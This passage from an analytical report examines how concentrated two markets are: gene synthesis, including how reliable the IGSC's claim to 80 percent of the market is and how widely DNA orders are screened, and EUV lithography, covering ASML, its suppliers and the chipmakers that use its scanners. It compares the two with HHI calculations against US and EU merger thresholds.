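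Journalists soon changed the meaning of the 80 percent figure. A day after the launch, European Biotechnology Science and Industry News wrote in *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009) that the five companies held 80 percent of the synthetic DNA market, which would include oligos. GEN began its article by saying they accounted for 80 percent of all synthesized genes and mentioned capacity only later.

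The original claim was plausible for its time. GEN counted 40 to 50 gene synthesis companies, so an 80 percent share would mean an average of 16 percent for each of the five founders and about half a percent for each of the others. GenScript's prospectus later put its share of the 2014 market at a quarter, so a founder could be that large. But the founders also had a reason to choose a generous figure, because they were offering their protocol as a model for regulation. A second industry group, the International Association Synthetic Biology, published its own screening code in 2009, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026). Nobody knows how many companies followed that code, so even then the IGSC's market share did not show how much of the market was screened.

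### The same number for a larger group

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (2017) announced that it had added the Korean company Bioneer, the gene synthesis arm of China's BGI, and a laboratory at the University of Edinburgh. Nine months later, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (2018) said that since 2009 it had "grown to represent approximately 80%" of world capacity. This suggests that its share was originally below 80 percent, but the five founders alone had claimed that much.

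Both statements could be true if companies outside the consortium grew quickly enough to offset the new members' contribution. It is also possible that nobody recalculated the figure. The 2018 announcement has no more data than the first one, so there is no way to tell.

GENEART, a founder of the IGSC, is now a Thermo Fisher brand. Blue Heron, another founder, belongs to Eurofins and remains a member, according to Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron's *sequence screening* page. Four of today's five largest gene companies (GenScript, Thermo Fisher, IDT and Eurofins) therefore either founded the IGSC or own a founder. The fifth, Twist Bioscience, did not exist in 2009. If the founders had 80 percent of the market then, and these five have 45 to 50 percent now, the founders' businesses have lost much of their share, and newer members would have to make up the difference.

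Later writers have mostly repeated the figure. Battelle, which sells screening software, still credits consortium members with about 80 percent of commercial capacity in *Who are the Organizations Behind Biosecurity Control Lists?* The Arms Control Association, in *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, dates the estimate to 2017, though it is eight years older. A few have been more careful. In 2022 the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a US research group, wrote in *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* that the percentages of screened and unscreened DNA are unknown, and attributed the 80 percent figure to the IGSC. RAND Europe traces the figure to 2009 and calls it unverified.

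### Who belongs to the IGSC now

The IGSC has 34 members in nine countries, according to a 2026 chapter by Alexanian and colleagues. They cite a web page consulted in November 2024, so the membership may have changed since.

Not all 34 members make DNA. The Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University lists IBBIS, the Geneva foundation behind the DNA synthesis map, as a member because it offers a free screening tool. Another member, Biolytic Lab Performance, describes its business as oligonucleotide synthesis technology. Kane and Parker interviewed 17 organisations besides the IGSC itself, including 14 members. Only eight of the 17 made genes from scratch, so at least six of the 14 members did not. As a rough estimate, if the whole membership had the same mix, at most about 19 members would make genes.

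To join the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a provider must show that it can screen orders, but EBRC notes that the consortium does not retest members. In 2018 the consortium said that its members supply genes only to validated end users, not to distributors or resellers. If members keep to this, resellers must buy genes from manufacturers outside the consortium.

### Can the sales figures add up to 80 percent?

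Since the five largest companies are all members, the test is how much the remaining members would have to sell. The answer depends heavily on which estimate of the top five is right:

| Share of the five largest companies | What other members would need | As a share of all sales outside the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 45 percent | 35 points | 64 percent |
| 50 percent | 30 points | 60 percent |
| 72.4 percent (QYResearch) | 7.6 points | 28 percent |

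With the lower estimates, the 80 percent claim looks too high. About 14 smaller members that make genes would have to hold 30 to 35 percent of the world market, or 2 to 2.5 percent each. Global Market Insights estimates the 2024 market at $952 million, so each company would need sales of $20 million to $24 million a year. BGI or Bioneer might well sell that much. It is harder to believe that a dozen others do, because if there are 100 gene makers, the average company outside the top five would sell only about $5 million.

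QYResearch's estimate of the world market, only $576 million, gives the opposite result. The same 14 companies would need about $3 million each, which is ordinary for a small provider. This holds only if QYResearch's five unnamed companies are all consortium members.

Some of the gap could also come from comparing revenue with capacity. For members to have 80 percent of capacity but only 50 percent of output, companies outside the consortium would have to use four times as large a share of their capacity as members do. That is unlikely, so idle capacity can explain a small gap but not one of 30 points.

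Price differences could explain more. The largest members specialise in cheap bulk DNA, while many small companies sell difficult sequences at higher prices. If members charged half as much per base as everyone else, 80 percent of the bases would bring them 67 percent of the revenue. The 80 percent figure could then be correct as a share of the bases in synthesised genes but too high as a share of revenue.

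The 80 percent figure could also be out of date. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), by the US think tank IFP, places a third of the world's providers of gene-length DNA in China, more than in any other country. Some Chinese companies belong to the IGSC, but growth among those that don't would have reduced the members' share.

Based on these figures, members probably hold between 50 and 80 percent of gene sales. The low end assumes that the five largest have 45 percent and the other members add only a few points. Eighty percent is possible, but it requires a high estimate for the top five or unusually large sales by mid-sized members.

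### Genes are not all DNA

The claim is much weaker when it covers all DNA synthesis rather than just gene synthesis. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, write that IGSC members voluntarily monitor an estimated 80 percent of global DNA synthesis. The estimate is only background in their paper, which describes SecureDNA, a free screening system.

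By Carlson's rough calculation, the world bought nearly five times as many bases of oligos as of genes in 2014. If IGSC members had made 80 percent of the genes and screened all of them, but screened no oligos, they would have screened about 14 percent of all the bases bought.

Some members do screen oligos, so the real share would be higher, but still well short of 80 percent because practice varies so much. Of the seven oligo makers that Kane and Parker interviewed in late 2023, three did not screen oligos at all, and most of the rest screened only those above a minimum length. Six IGSC organisations set that minimum at 200 nucleotides, the length in the consortium's protocol at the time, which excludes nearly all oligos. Others set it as low as 20. RAND Europe now describes the consortium's guidelines as covering anything over 50 base pairs, which includes longer oligos but not the very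 short ones that laboratories order in large numbers for diagnostic tests.

### The 69 companies that screen

Counting companies instead of sales gives a very different impression. Of the 1,000 companies on the IBBIS map, RAND Europe reports that 69 screen their orders and 16 do not. Nobody has established whether the other 915 screen. Zakaria and colleagues compare the same 69 with an earlier total of more than 700 companies, and describe them more exactly as having "publicly identifiable screening mechanisms".

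The 69 companies that screen could hold 80 percent of a market with 700 sellers if a few of them are very large. Their average share would be 1.16 percent, about 37 times the 0.03 percent average of the other 631 sellers. But if the top five hold 47 percent, the other 64 companies that screen need to average only about half a percent, or 16 times the average of the 631.

The gap shrinks further if we exclude companies that don't sell genes. IFP counts roughly 200 gene-length providers, more than the earlier estimate of 60 to 150 companies that make genes themselves, either because IFP includes some resellers or because that estimate is too low. If all 69 consortium members were among the 200, they would need to be about eight times as large as the others, on average, to account for 80 percent of the market. The number of companies is therefore compatible with the 80 percent claim but isn't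 evidence for it.

The IBBIS figures are consistent with anywhere from 7 to 98 percent of companies screening. A provider can check every order without mentioning it on its website, and a small firm that knows all its customers may never have written its practice down. IFP argues against publishing lists of companies that screen, because they would also reveal which ones don't.

The true figure is probably nearer the low end, at least in poorer regions. According to Zakaria and colleagues, the African researchers IBBIS interviewed reported little or no screening by the providers they used. Screening also takes staff time, and most companies have no legal duty to do it.

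Of the 85 companies whose practice IBBIS has established, 69 (81 percent) screen. This does not independently support the IGSC's figure, because it is a share of companies rather than capacity, and companies that screen have more reason to make their practice public than companies that don't.

Separately, IFP wants more than 80 percent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. In its model of an attacker choosing among providers, screening brings little benefit when few companies do it, but the benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50 to 60 percent. A reader who confused this target with the IGSC's claim might think the industry had already reached it, but the 69 companies are 7 percent of the IBBIS list.

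### Do 20 percent of orders go unscreened?

Policy papers often put the unscreened share of orders at 20 percent. Hovde and colleagues write that "experts estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened". Their link appears to lead to a project page by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. On that page, NTI says that IGSC members represent an estimated 80 percent of the DNA synthesis market, and concludes that about one in five orders "likely goes unscreened".

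The 20 percent figure is therefore 100 minus 80, and citing both figures as if they confirmed each other counts the same claim twice. It is also older than it looks, since NTI's page describes the Common Mechanism, a screening tool that IBBIS has since released, as still in development. Hovde and colleagues say only that IGSC members have the majority of gene synthesis capacity, which would be true at 55 percent as well as at 80.

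The subtraction also depends on several assumptions. The first is that market share equals share of orders. If companies outside the IGSC had 20 percent of revenue but their average order was worth half as much as a member's, they would fill a third of all orders.

Some companies outside the consortium also screen their orders. IBBIS lists 69 companies that screen and the IGSC has about 34 members, so at least 35 of the 69 are not members unless the roster has grown a lot. The 20 percent figure also assumes that no outside company screens, so these companies' orders should be subtracted from it.

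The calculation also assumes that members screen everything they sell, but even careful companies don't check short oligos. Unscreened sales by members raise the true unscreened share, while screening by non-members lowers it. The 20 percent figure could be too high or too low for gene-length orders, but it is probably much too low for all synthetic DNA orders, because so many of them are for short oligos.

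### How little direct evidence there is

The fullest public account of what providers actually do is Kane and Parker's *Screening State of Play*, and it depends on a small and unusual group. They contacted 56 organisations between September and November 2023, with these results:

| Outcome | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Gave an interview or written answers | 18 |
| Declined | 15 |
| Did not reply | 13 |
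| Began arranging to take part, then stopped replying | 6 |
| Declined an interview but gave some information | 4 |

Only three of the 18 respondents were outside the consortium, so the study provides very little evidence about how non-members behave. Kane and Parker found some of their contacts on the IGSC's website, and companies with good procedures are presumably more willing to discuss them. The study does show how much practice differs even among members. Only seven respondents, for instance, regularly or randomly tested whether their screening worked. It cannot show what share of the world's orders anyone screens, and Kane and Parker do not use it that way.

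Checking the 80 percent figure would require total sales by IGSC members and total sales by all suppliers, for the same product in the same year. The consortium could produce the first total by having its members report their gene sales, orders and bases shipped to an outside accountant, who would publish only the sums to protect each company's figures. Those sums would replace "capacity" with something measurable.

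The second total is harder to find, because hundreds of private companies would have to cooperate. Universities and research funders keep purchase records, so a researcher could instead take a random sample of gene orders from laboratories in several countries and record how many went to consortium members. This would give the members' share without an estimate of the size of the world market. The sample would need to include China, where many of the sellers are, and count oligos separately.

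Finding out how much of the industry screens would take a separate survey. A random sample of 100 of the 915 companies with unknown practices would give the share that screen to within about ten percentage points, provided that nearly all of them answered. Kane and Parker got full answers from a third, so a mandatory survey by a regulator would work better than a voluntary one. The survey would also have to weight each company by its sales, since one large provider may fill more orders than a hundred small ones.

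## Why is there one maker of EUV scanners, and how many chipmakers use them?

ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners because its two rivals, Nikon and Canon of Japan, gave up on the technology around 2010, years before it worked well enough to earn money. ASML kept going, with help from its largest customers. Five chipmakers now use its EUV scanners in volume production: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK hynix and Micron. A sixth, Rapidus of Japan, is preparing to do so.

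### How ASML outlasted Nikon and Canon

In the mid-1990s, much of the leading research on EUV took place at three US government laboratories: Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley and Sandia. When federal funding ran out, Intel, AMD and Motorola formed a consortium, EUV LLC, in 1997. It paid the laboratories about $250 million to continue, in return for rights to the results. The consortium still needed a company to turn the research into a product, and no American firm was a leading maker of scanners. Nikon and Canon dominated the market, and ASML was a fast-growing third.

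US officials and members of Congress objected to giving publicly funded EUV research to Japanese competitors, so Nikon and Canon did not take part. ASML joined the research in 1999 after promising to do part of the work in the United States. In 2001, ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, a struggling American scanner maker that also had access to the technology.

The consortium gave ASML a head start but not a monopoly. Nikon and Canon ran their own EUV programmes with Japanese government support, and Nikon had built complete prototypes by about 2008. Their losses in the older DUV business probably hurt them more than ASML's head start did. In the mid-2000s ASML took the lead in immersion lithography, which puts a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Nikon followed later, and Canon never sold immersion machines in volume. Both companies therefore had less revenue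 just as the costs of EUV were rising, and both ended their EUV programmes after the 2008 financial crisis.

ASML began shipping pre-production EUV machines in 2010, but they printed only a handful of wafers an hour. In 2012 its three largest customers agreed to help by buying shares for about €3.85 billion in total. Intel bought 15 percent of the company, TSMC 5 percent and Samsung 3 percent. They also promised €1.38 billion for research over five years.

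Only €1.38 billion of the money from this deal paid for research, and some of that went towards machines for larger wafers, a project the industry later dropped. ASML passed the remaining €3.85 billion on to its other shareholders, though accounts of the deal often treat the whole sum as an investment in EUV. The three companies most likely to buy EUV scanners had also publicly backed one supplier, which probably mattered as much as the money. Any other firm considering a return to EUV would have had to win over customers who were already paying for ASML's version.

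The weakest part of the machine was the light source, made by Cymer, a San Diego company. ASML bought Cymer in 2013 for about €1.95 billion and took over development of the light source. Samsung began volume production with EUV in 2018 and TSMC in 2019, about twenty years after the consortium started.

### From tin droplet to wafer

EUV scanners are hard to build mostly because they lose light along the way. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so a scanner has to send the light through a near-vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror also absorbs some of the light.

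1. A generator fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber. Each is roughly a third as wide as a human hair.
2. A carbon dioxide laser hits every droplet twice. A weak pulse flattens the droplet into a disc, and a much stronger one turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that it gives off EUV light. Tens of kilowatts of laser light yield a few hundred watts of usable EUV.
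3. A curved mirror, the collector, gathers the light. Tin from the explosions would soon coat it, so hydrogen flows through the chamber to carry the debris away.
4. More mirrors shape the beam and direct it onto the mask, which is itself a patterned mirror.
5. The projection optics, a set of six mirrors in the standard machine, shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size and focus it on the wafer.
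6. A stage moves the wafer between exposures with errors of around a nanometre.

Each mirror is a stack of dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Even a very good mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, so about 2 percent remains after eleven reflections (0.7 to the eleventh power). If each mirror reflected 65 percent instead, less than 1 percent would remain, and the scanner would need more than twice the source power to work at the same speed.

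Speed matters because a chipmaker has to spread the cost of the machine over the wafers it prints. ASML reports in its annual figures that its current standard model, the NXE:3800E, prints 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model. At around a hundred exposures per wafer, that is one wafer every 16 seconds and one exposure roughly every sixth of a second.

A rival would need a bright source, nearly perfect mirrors and a very fast, precise stage in one machine. Laboratories first printed fine lines with EUV in the 1980s, but doing so thousands of times an hour, day after day, took another three decades.

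### Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer

ASML designs and assembles the scanner but buys many of its parts. It has 5,100 suppliers, but a few of the most important components each come from a single supplier.

The German company Zeiss makes all the mirrors for the optics. ASML bought 24.9 percent of Zeiss's semiconductor business in 2016 for €1 billion, partly to pay for the larger mirrors of the High NA machine. Zeiss depends on ASML in turn, since no one else buys EUV scanner optics in quantity. Trumpf, a family-owned German maker of industrial lasers, supplies the high-power laser that hits the tin. Cymer, now part of ASML, builds the rest of the light source.

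Cymer had a competitor in Gigaphoton, a Japanese company that makes lasers for DUV machines. Gigaphoton developed its own tin-droplet source, using a laser from Mitsubishi Electric, but it had no scanner maker to sell to because ASML had bought Cymer, and Nikon and Canon had left EUV. Trumpf is a near-sole supplier rather than the only one because Mitsubishi Electric has also built such a laser, though not for a machine in volume production. Zeiss is harder to replace because its mirrors have no comparable second source.

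ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners, but it depends on its supply chain to build them. If Zeiss stopped delivering, ASML could not make the scanners, so more than one company could halt production.

### How many machines, at what price?

ASML sold 48 EUV scanners in 2025, four of them High NA. It sold about 300 between 2018 and 2025, starting with 18 in 2018 and peaking at 53 in 2023.

ASML (2026) gives a capacity of around 65 low-NA machines, the standard kind, for 2026. That is about 48 percent more than the 44 low-NA machines of 2025. Comparing 65 with the 2025 total of 48 would understate the increase at 35 percent, because that total includes other machines.

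EUV scanners brought in about €11.6 billion in 2025, an average of €242 million each. The four High NA machines raise that average. At the commonly reported price of about €350 million each, they would account for €1.4 billion, leaving an average of about €232 million for each standard machine.

*阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026), an AI-generated article from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that ASML expects EUV revenue to grow by more than 45 percent in 2026, other system sales by about 20 percent, and service and upgrades by about 50 percent. These rates are probably right, because applying them to the 2025 figures gives a total of about €44.5 billion, the middle of ASML's own forecast.

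| | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard EUV scanners | 44 | about 65 |
| EUV revenue | €11.6 billion | about €17 billion |
| All system sales | €24.5 billion | about €32 billion |
| EUV share of system sales | 47% | about 52% |
| Total sales, with service and upgrades | €32.7 billion | €44–45 billion |

ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from €9.3 billion in the second, and sold 113 new lithography systems of all kinds, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Service and upgrades made up €3.3 billion of sales.

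ASML's order backlog stood at €38.8 billion at the end of 2025, about 14 months of sales at that year's pace. For the third quarter of 2025, ASML (2025) reported €5.4 billion in new orders. Two thirds of that was for EUV, which then made up well under half of the systems the company was delivering. The backlog has been harder to follow since ASML stopped publishing quarterly orders in 2026.

Other evidence suggests that the backlog has grown since. 虎嗅网's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) reports that ASML's contract liabilities, which are mostly customer payments for goods it has yet to deliver, rose from €3.37 billion at the start of 2026 to €9.3 billion. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that some customers have asked about ordering for 2029 and 2030. The rise in contract liabilities is weak evidence on its own, because a company can ask for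 larger deposits without winning more orders, but it is consistent with these customer inquiries.

ASML plans to raise its capacity to build standard EUV machines by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85. In July 2026 it was looking into another 30 percent increase for 2028, to about 110. By October it expected even this to fall short of demand and was looking for ways to add more. Newer models are also faster, so the printing capacity added each year grows more than the number of machines. The NXE:3800F, due in 2027, should process 260 wafers an hour. If every standard machine sold in 2027 were that model and ASML sold 30 percent more machines than in 2026, they would add 47 percent more printing capacity than the 2026 machines did.

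Scarcity has also given ASML more power to raise prices. Hsiao (2026), in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*, reported that in July 2026 executives saw room for increases, and that ASML was planning them across its equipment despite resistance from TSMC, its largest customer. TSMC can argue about the price but has no second supplier, and ASML has few other customers for machines that cost over €200 million.

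### Is ASML's share 100 percent or 90?

ASML has 100 percent of the market for EUV scanners. Press articles often give its share of the whole lithography market as about 90 percent, usually without specifying whether that means revenue or machines, or which types of machine are included.

ASML earns about 90 percent of lithography revenue. Its EUV and DUV scanners brought in close to €24 billion in 2025. Canon and Nikon each earn very roughly €1 billion to €1.5 billion a year from lithography, including machines that make display panels. Those figures put ASML's share between 89 and 92 percent, and excluding the display machines would raise it.

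ASML's share is much lower when measured by number of machines, at roughly 60 percent of the combined total for ASML, Canon and Nikon. ASML sold 266 new systems in the first nine months of 2026, a rate of about 355 a year. Canon sells around 200 chip lithography machines a year, mostly simple, cheap models for older or less demanding layers, and Nikon sells a few dozen.

| Market | ASML's share |
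|---|---|
| EUV scanners | 100% |
| All lithography, by revenue | about 90% |
| All chip lithography, by machines | about 60% |

A fourth seller, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, makes older types of machine for Chinese factories. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, does not regard Chinese makers as a competitive threat, according to 财新网's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026), though he has an incentive to reassure investors.

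For a chipmaker that needs EUV, the relevant figure is ASML's 100 percent share of EUV scanners. Nikon's immersion scanners can replace some of ASML's DUV scanners in the same factory, but they can't print patterns as fine as an EUV scanner can in a single exposure.

### The chipmakers that use EUV

Far fewer companies buy EUV scanners than buy synthetic DNA. Research centres such as imec in Belgium also have access to the machines, but only these companies use them, or plan to, for commercial production:

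| Company | What it makes with EUV | Volume production with EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung (South Korea) | Processors, for itself and others, and memory | Since 2018 |
| TSMC (Taiwan) | Processors designed by other companies | Since 2019 |
| SK hynix (South Korea) | Memory | Since 2021 |
| Intel (United States) | Processors, mostly its own | Since 2023 |
| Micron (United States) | Memory | Since 2025 |
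| Rapidus (Japan) | Processors designed by other companies | Planned for 2027 |

If the first five took all 65 standard machines of 2026, they would average 13 each, though the split is surely uneven. TSMC said in 2020 that it had about half of all the EUV scanners in use. Nobody publishes a current count by customer.

The three memory makers use EUV to make DRAM, the fast working memory that every computer needs. AI processors depend on a stacked form of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory. According to the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, SK hynix and Samsung each had about a third of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and Micron had about a quarter, for a combined share of just over 90 percent. All three still sell older types of DRAM that don't need EUV, but ASML names DRAM as an area where EUV use grew quickly in 2025.

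High NA has even fewer users. Intel received the first machine, and SK hynix got its first in 2025, according to Moomoo's *ASML Holding Q3 2025 earnings conference call* (2025). At the end of that year, High NA was still mainly being tested. Customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High NA systems, about as many as one standard scanner would process in ten weeks at full speed.

Some advanced chipmakers have no EUV scanners. The most important is SMIC, China's largest foundry, which has none because the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship one to China. SMIC instead uses DUV scanners with multiple patterning to make processors roughly comparable to those TSMC first produced in 2018, and small quantities of more advanced ones. The extra steps probably mean fewer working chips per wafer. China is still a large customer for ASML's other products and should account for about 20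 percent of its 2026 sales, or about €9 billion.

### Why TSMC has more than one market share

Sources often put TSMC's share of the foundry business at about 70 percent and its share of the most advanced chips at about 90 percent. Both figures can be correct because they cover different products.

TrendForce estimated these shares of all foundry revenue for the third quarter of 2025:

| Foundry | Share of revenue |
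|---|---|
| TSMC | 71% |
| Samsung | 7% |
| SMIC | 5% |
| UMC (Taiwan) | 4% |
| GlobalFoundries (United States) | 4% |

The total includes chips for cars, household appliances and power supplies, which factories make with older processes that don't use EUV. UMC and GlobalFoundries sell only chips made this way.

TSMC earned about 60 percent of its wafer revenue that quarter from its 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes, both of which use EUV. (The names are labels for generations of technology and no longer refer to a measurement of anything on the chip.) Since TSMC had 71 percent of all foundry revenue, its leading-edge chips alone made up about 43 percent. Samsung is the only other foundry with much business at this level, but it doesn't publish how much. TSMC's share of leading-edge foundry revenue was 92 percent if half of Samsung's 7 percent came from comparable processes, and 86 percent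 if all of it did.

TSMC is much less dominant in older processes. It has a little over half of that market, with its remaining 28 points against 22 to 26 for all other companies combined.

These figures omit Intel because it makes most of its chips for itself. That is reasonable in a study of the foundry business, but it misleads anyone counting the companies able to make leading-edge chips, since Intel is one of them. Intel's manufacturing arm had revenue of about $4.2 billion in the same quarter, nearly all from Intel's own product divisions, while TSMC took in about $20 billion from its two leading processes. If all of Intel's output and all of Samsung's foundry work counted as leading-edge, TSMC's share would fall to about 73 percent. Its actual share is higher, because much of Intel's output came from an older process that doesn't use EUV.

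Even so, revenue share is a poor measure of whether an AI developer could switch chipmakers. Intel and Samsung both offer to make leading-edge chips for outside customers, but a design made for TSMC's process would need months of re-engineering before another company could manufacture it. Rapidus has yet to show that it can produce in volume. Most designers of AI processors will therefore depend on TSMC for the next year or two, and TSMC, Intel and Samsung all depend on ASML for EUV scanners.

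## How concentrated are the two markets on the same scale?

EUV scanners score 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the highest possible score. Gene synthesis probably scores between 500 and 1,500. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so EUV scanners qualify and gene synthesis probably does not. The gene synthesis score is a range because most companies' market shares are not public, and it depends heavily on how the market is defined. Synthetic DNA also looks much more concentrated if we count governments instead of companies.

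### Scanners and chips

ASML earns roughly 90 percent of revenue in lithography as a whole, which contributes 8,100 points (90 squared). The other 10 percent adds 100 points if one rival earns all of it and almost nothing if many small firms share it. Canon and Nikon split that 10 percent about evenly, which puts the total near 8,150.

| Market | Largest firm's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | 100% | 10,000 |
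| All lithography, by revenue | about 90% | 8,100–8,200 |
| Lithography without EUV, by revenue | 81–86% | 6,700–7,500 |
| All chip lithography, by machines | about 60% | about 4,800 |
| Leading-edge foundry work | 86–92% | 7,600–8,500 |
| All foundry work | 71% | about 5,150 |
| Foundry work on older processes | 52–56% | 3,000–3,500 |
| DRAM memory | about 33% | 2,800–2,900 |

The third row excludes EUV revenue, which made up €11.6 billion of ASML's nearly €24 billion in scanner sales in 2025. That leaves ASML with about €12.4 billion, compared with €2 billion to €3 billion for Canon and Nikon together, so ASML would dominate lithography even without EUV. The row for machines assumes shares of 60 percent for ASML, 34 percent for Canon and 6 percent for Nikon.

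The squares of the five published foundry shares (71, 7, 5, 4 and 4 percent) add up to 5,041 + 49 + 25 + 16 + 16 = 5,147. The remaining 9 percent belongs to firms with no more than 4 percent each, so it can add at most 33 points. The leading-edge row counts only TSMC and Samsung. Including Intel's production for its own products could lower that score to about 5,700. The DRAM score uses assumed shares of 33 percent each for SK hynix and Samsung and 25 percent for Micron.

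Concentration ratios don't distinguish these markets well. The five largest firms in each market account for all of EUV, practically all of lithography and 91 percent of foundry revenue, but the HHI for foundries is about half the HHI for EUV scanners.

### Gene synthesis

The calculation for gene synthesis has to use the combined share of the five largest companies, which published estimates put at about 47 or 72 percent. The individual shares of those five and of the other companies are missing.

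Suppose the five hold 47.5 percent, the middle of RAND Europe's range, in equal shares of 9.5 percent. Together they contribute 5 × 9.5², or 451 points. If 100 small firms split the other 52.5 percent equally, they add only 28 points, for a total of about 480. At the other extreme, five more firms hold 9.5 percent each and a sixth holds 5 percent. These six add 476 points, for a total of about 930.

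The same method gives these scores for other assumptions:

| Assumption about the five largest | HHI if 100 small firms share the rest | HHI if firms as large as the fifth share the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal firms with 47.5% | 480 | 930 |
| Leader with 14.6%, all five with 47.1% (Global Market Insights) | 505 | 890 |
| Leader with 25.6%, all five with 47.5% | 800 | 1,055 |
| Five equal firms with 72.4% (QYResearch) | 1,055 | 1,430 |
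| Five equal firms with 80% | 1,285 | 1,550 |

The table assumes that the top five companies have equal shares, except for the leaders named in the second and third rows. The third row uses GenScript's 2014 share and the last uses the founders' 2009 claim, so both are probably too high for today. The left-hand column is more realistic, because a market with six or more companies the size of Twist or GenScript outside the top five would be hard to overlook. The exact number of small firms makes little difference. With 60 instead of 100, the first row would be about 500.

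Unequal shares would raise the scores, but no division of the market reaches 1,800 if the top five companies have 72.4 percent and none has more than 25.6 percent. The most uneven division, with two companies at 25.6 percent and a third at 21.2 percent, gives about 1,760. A single company with only tiny rivals would need about 42 percent to reach 1,800, and no published estimate gives any gene synthesis company a share near that.

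In 2014, Carlson's *On DNA and Transistors* described "four or 5 companies vying for market share." GEN had counted 40 to 50 gene synthesis companies five years earlier, so Carlson probably meant only the main competitors. If those four or five had been the only sellers, with GenScript at 25.6 percent and the others splitting the rest equally, the HHI would have been higher, between 2,040 and 2,500.

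360iResearch may already have done this calculation with better data. GII's *Gene Synthesis Market by Product, Technology*, the sales listing for the 360iResearch report, lists a concentration ratio and an HHI for 2025 in the table of contents, but the values are only in the paid report. They would also cover a much broader market, worth $5.19 billion.

### The American and European thresholds

From 1982 to 2010, US agencies classed a market as highly concentrated if its HHI was above 1,800, and the 2023 merger guidelines restored that threshold, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*. From 2010 to 2023, the agencies used a threshold of 2,500 and classed markets between 1,500 and 2,500 as moderately concentrated. *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (Quillian and Nabili, 2025) lists the return to the lower threshold among the most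 significant changes in those guidelines.

Every chip market in the first table is highly concentrated by either standard. Gene synthesis is unconcentrated or moderately concentrated by the 2023 standard, depending on the assumption. By the 2010 standard it would be unconcentrated in every case except the upper end of the 80 percent claim.

The European Commission uses the HHI differently. It sets safe harbours, combinations of figures below which a merger is unlikely to raise concerns, and does not sort markets into classes. Its 2004 guidelines had lines at 1,000 and 2,000, as Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft Merger Guidelines* sets out:

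| HHI after the merger | Safe harbour in the 2004 guidelines | Safe harbour in the April 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | Any increase | Any increase |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | Increase below 250 | Increase below 250 |
| Above 2,000 | Increase below 150 | Increase below 150, if the merging firms have less than 50% |

The draft also exempts any merger of firms with a combined share below 25 percent. According to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026), the Commission adopted the final guidelines on 7 December 2026, and they apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027. Baker McKenzie had written in *The Commission's proposed Merger Guidelines* (2026) that major changes to the draft were unlikely, though it expected companies to ask for clearer guidance on the HHI thresholds.

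The draft guidelines also sort individual market shares into five bands, from "low" (under 10 percent) to "very high" (50 percent or more), according to Skadden's *EC’s Draft Merger Guidelines Open New Arguments for Merger Parties* (2026). ASML and TSMC are in the top band. GenScript's estimated 14.6 percent is "moderate" (10 to 25 percent), and its 2014 share would just have reached "material".

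These rules would let the large gene companies grow without much trouble. When two firms merge, the HHI rises by twice the product of their shares. If two companies with 9.5 percent each merged, it would rise by about 180 points, to between 660 and 1,110. Their combined 19 percent would be inside the draft's safe harbour. The market would also not be concentrated enough for the US presumption of harm, which, according to the US Department of Justice, requires an increase of more than 100 points in a market with an HHI above 1,800.

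### Genes, oligos, countries and single products

Adding oligos to the market changes who leads it. In Frost & Sullivan's survey for 2014, GenScript was first in gene synthesis with 25.6 percent, but third in DNA synthesis as a whole with 10.6 percent, presumably because two other companies sold far more oligos. The top three therefore had at least 32 percent of that wider market, and its HHI was at least 340. The survey's public figures don't give an upper limit, since either of the two leaders could have been much larger than GenScript.

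A simple formula shows how much depends on oligos. They made up about 64 percent of combined sales in 2014. If no company had sold both products, the combined score would have been:

HHI = 0.36² × HHI of genes + 0.64² × HHI of oligos

Even a gene score of 930 would have contributed only about 120 points to the combined score. The combined market would have been highly concentrated only if oligos alone scored more than about 4,100. Companies such as IDT sell both genes and oligos, which raises the combined score, but the increase can't be calculated without their oligo shares.

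Mixing data from different research firms would hide this effect. Roots Analysis' *DNA Synthesis Market* values all DNA synthesis at $1.20 billion in 2025, while Global Market Insights values genes alone at about $1.1 billion. Combining the two figures would suggest that oligos add only about $0.1 billion.

Measuring concentration in one country instead of the world can raise the HHI or leave it unchanged. If every company sold the same proportion of its output in each country, each national market would have the same HHI as the world. Global Market Insights estimates that the United States accounts for 38 percent of the world market. A company with 14.6 percent of world sales that sold only in the United States would have about 38 percent of the US market and would add about 1,500 points to the US HHI by itself. Real companies fall between these two cases, but they do not publish gene sales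 by country.

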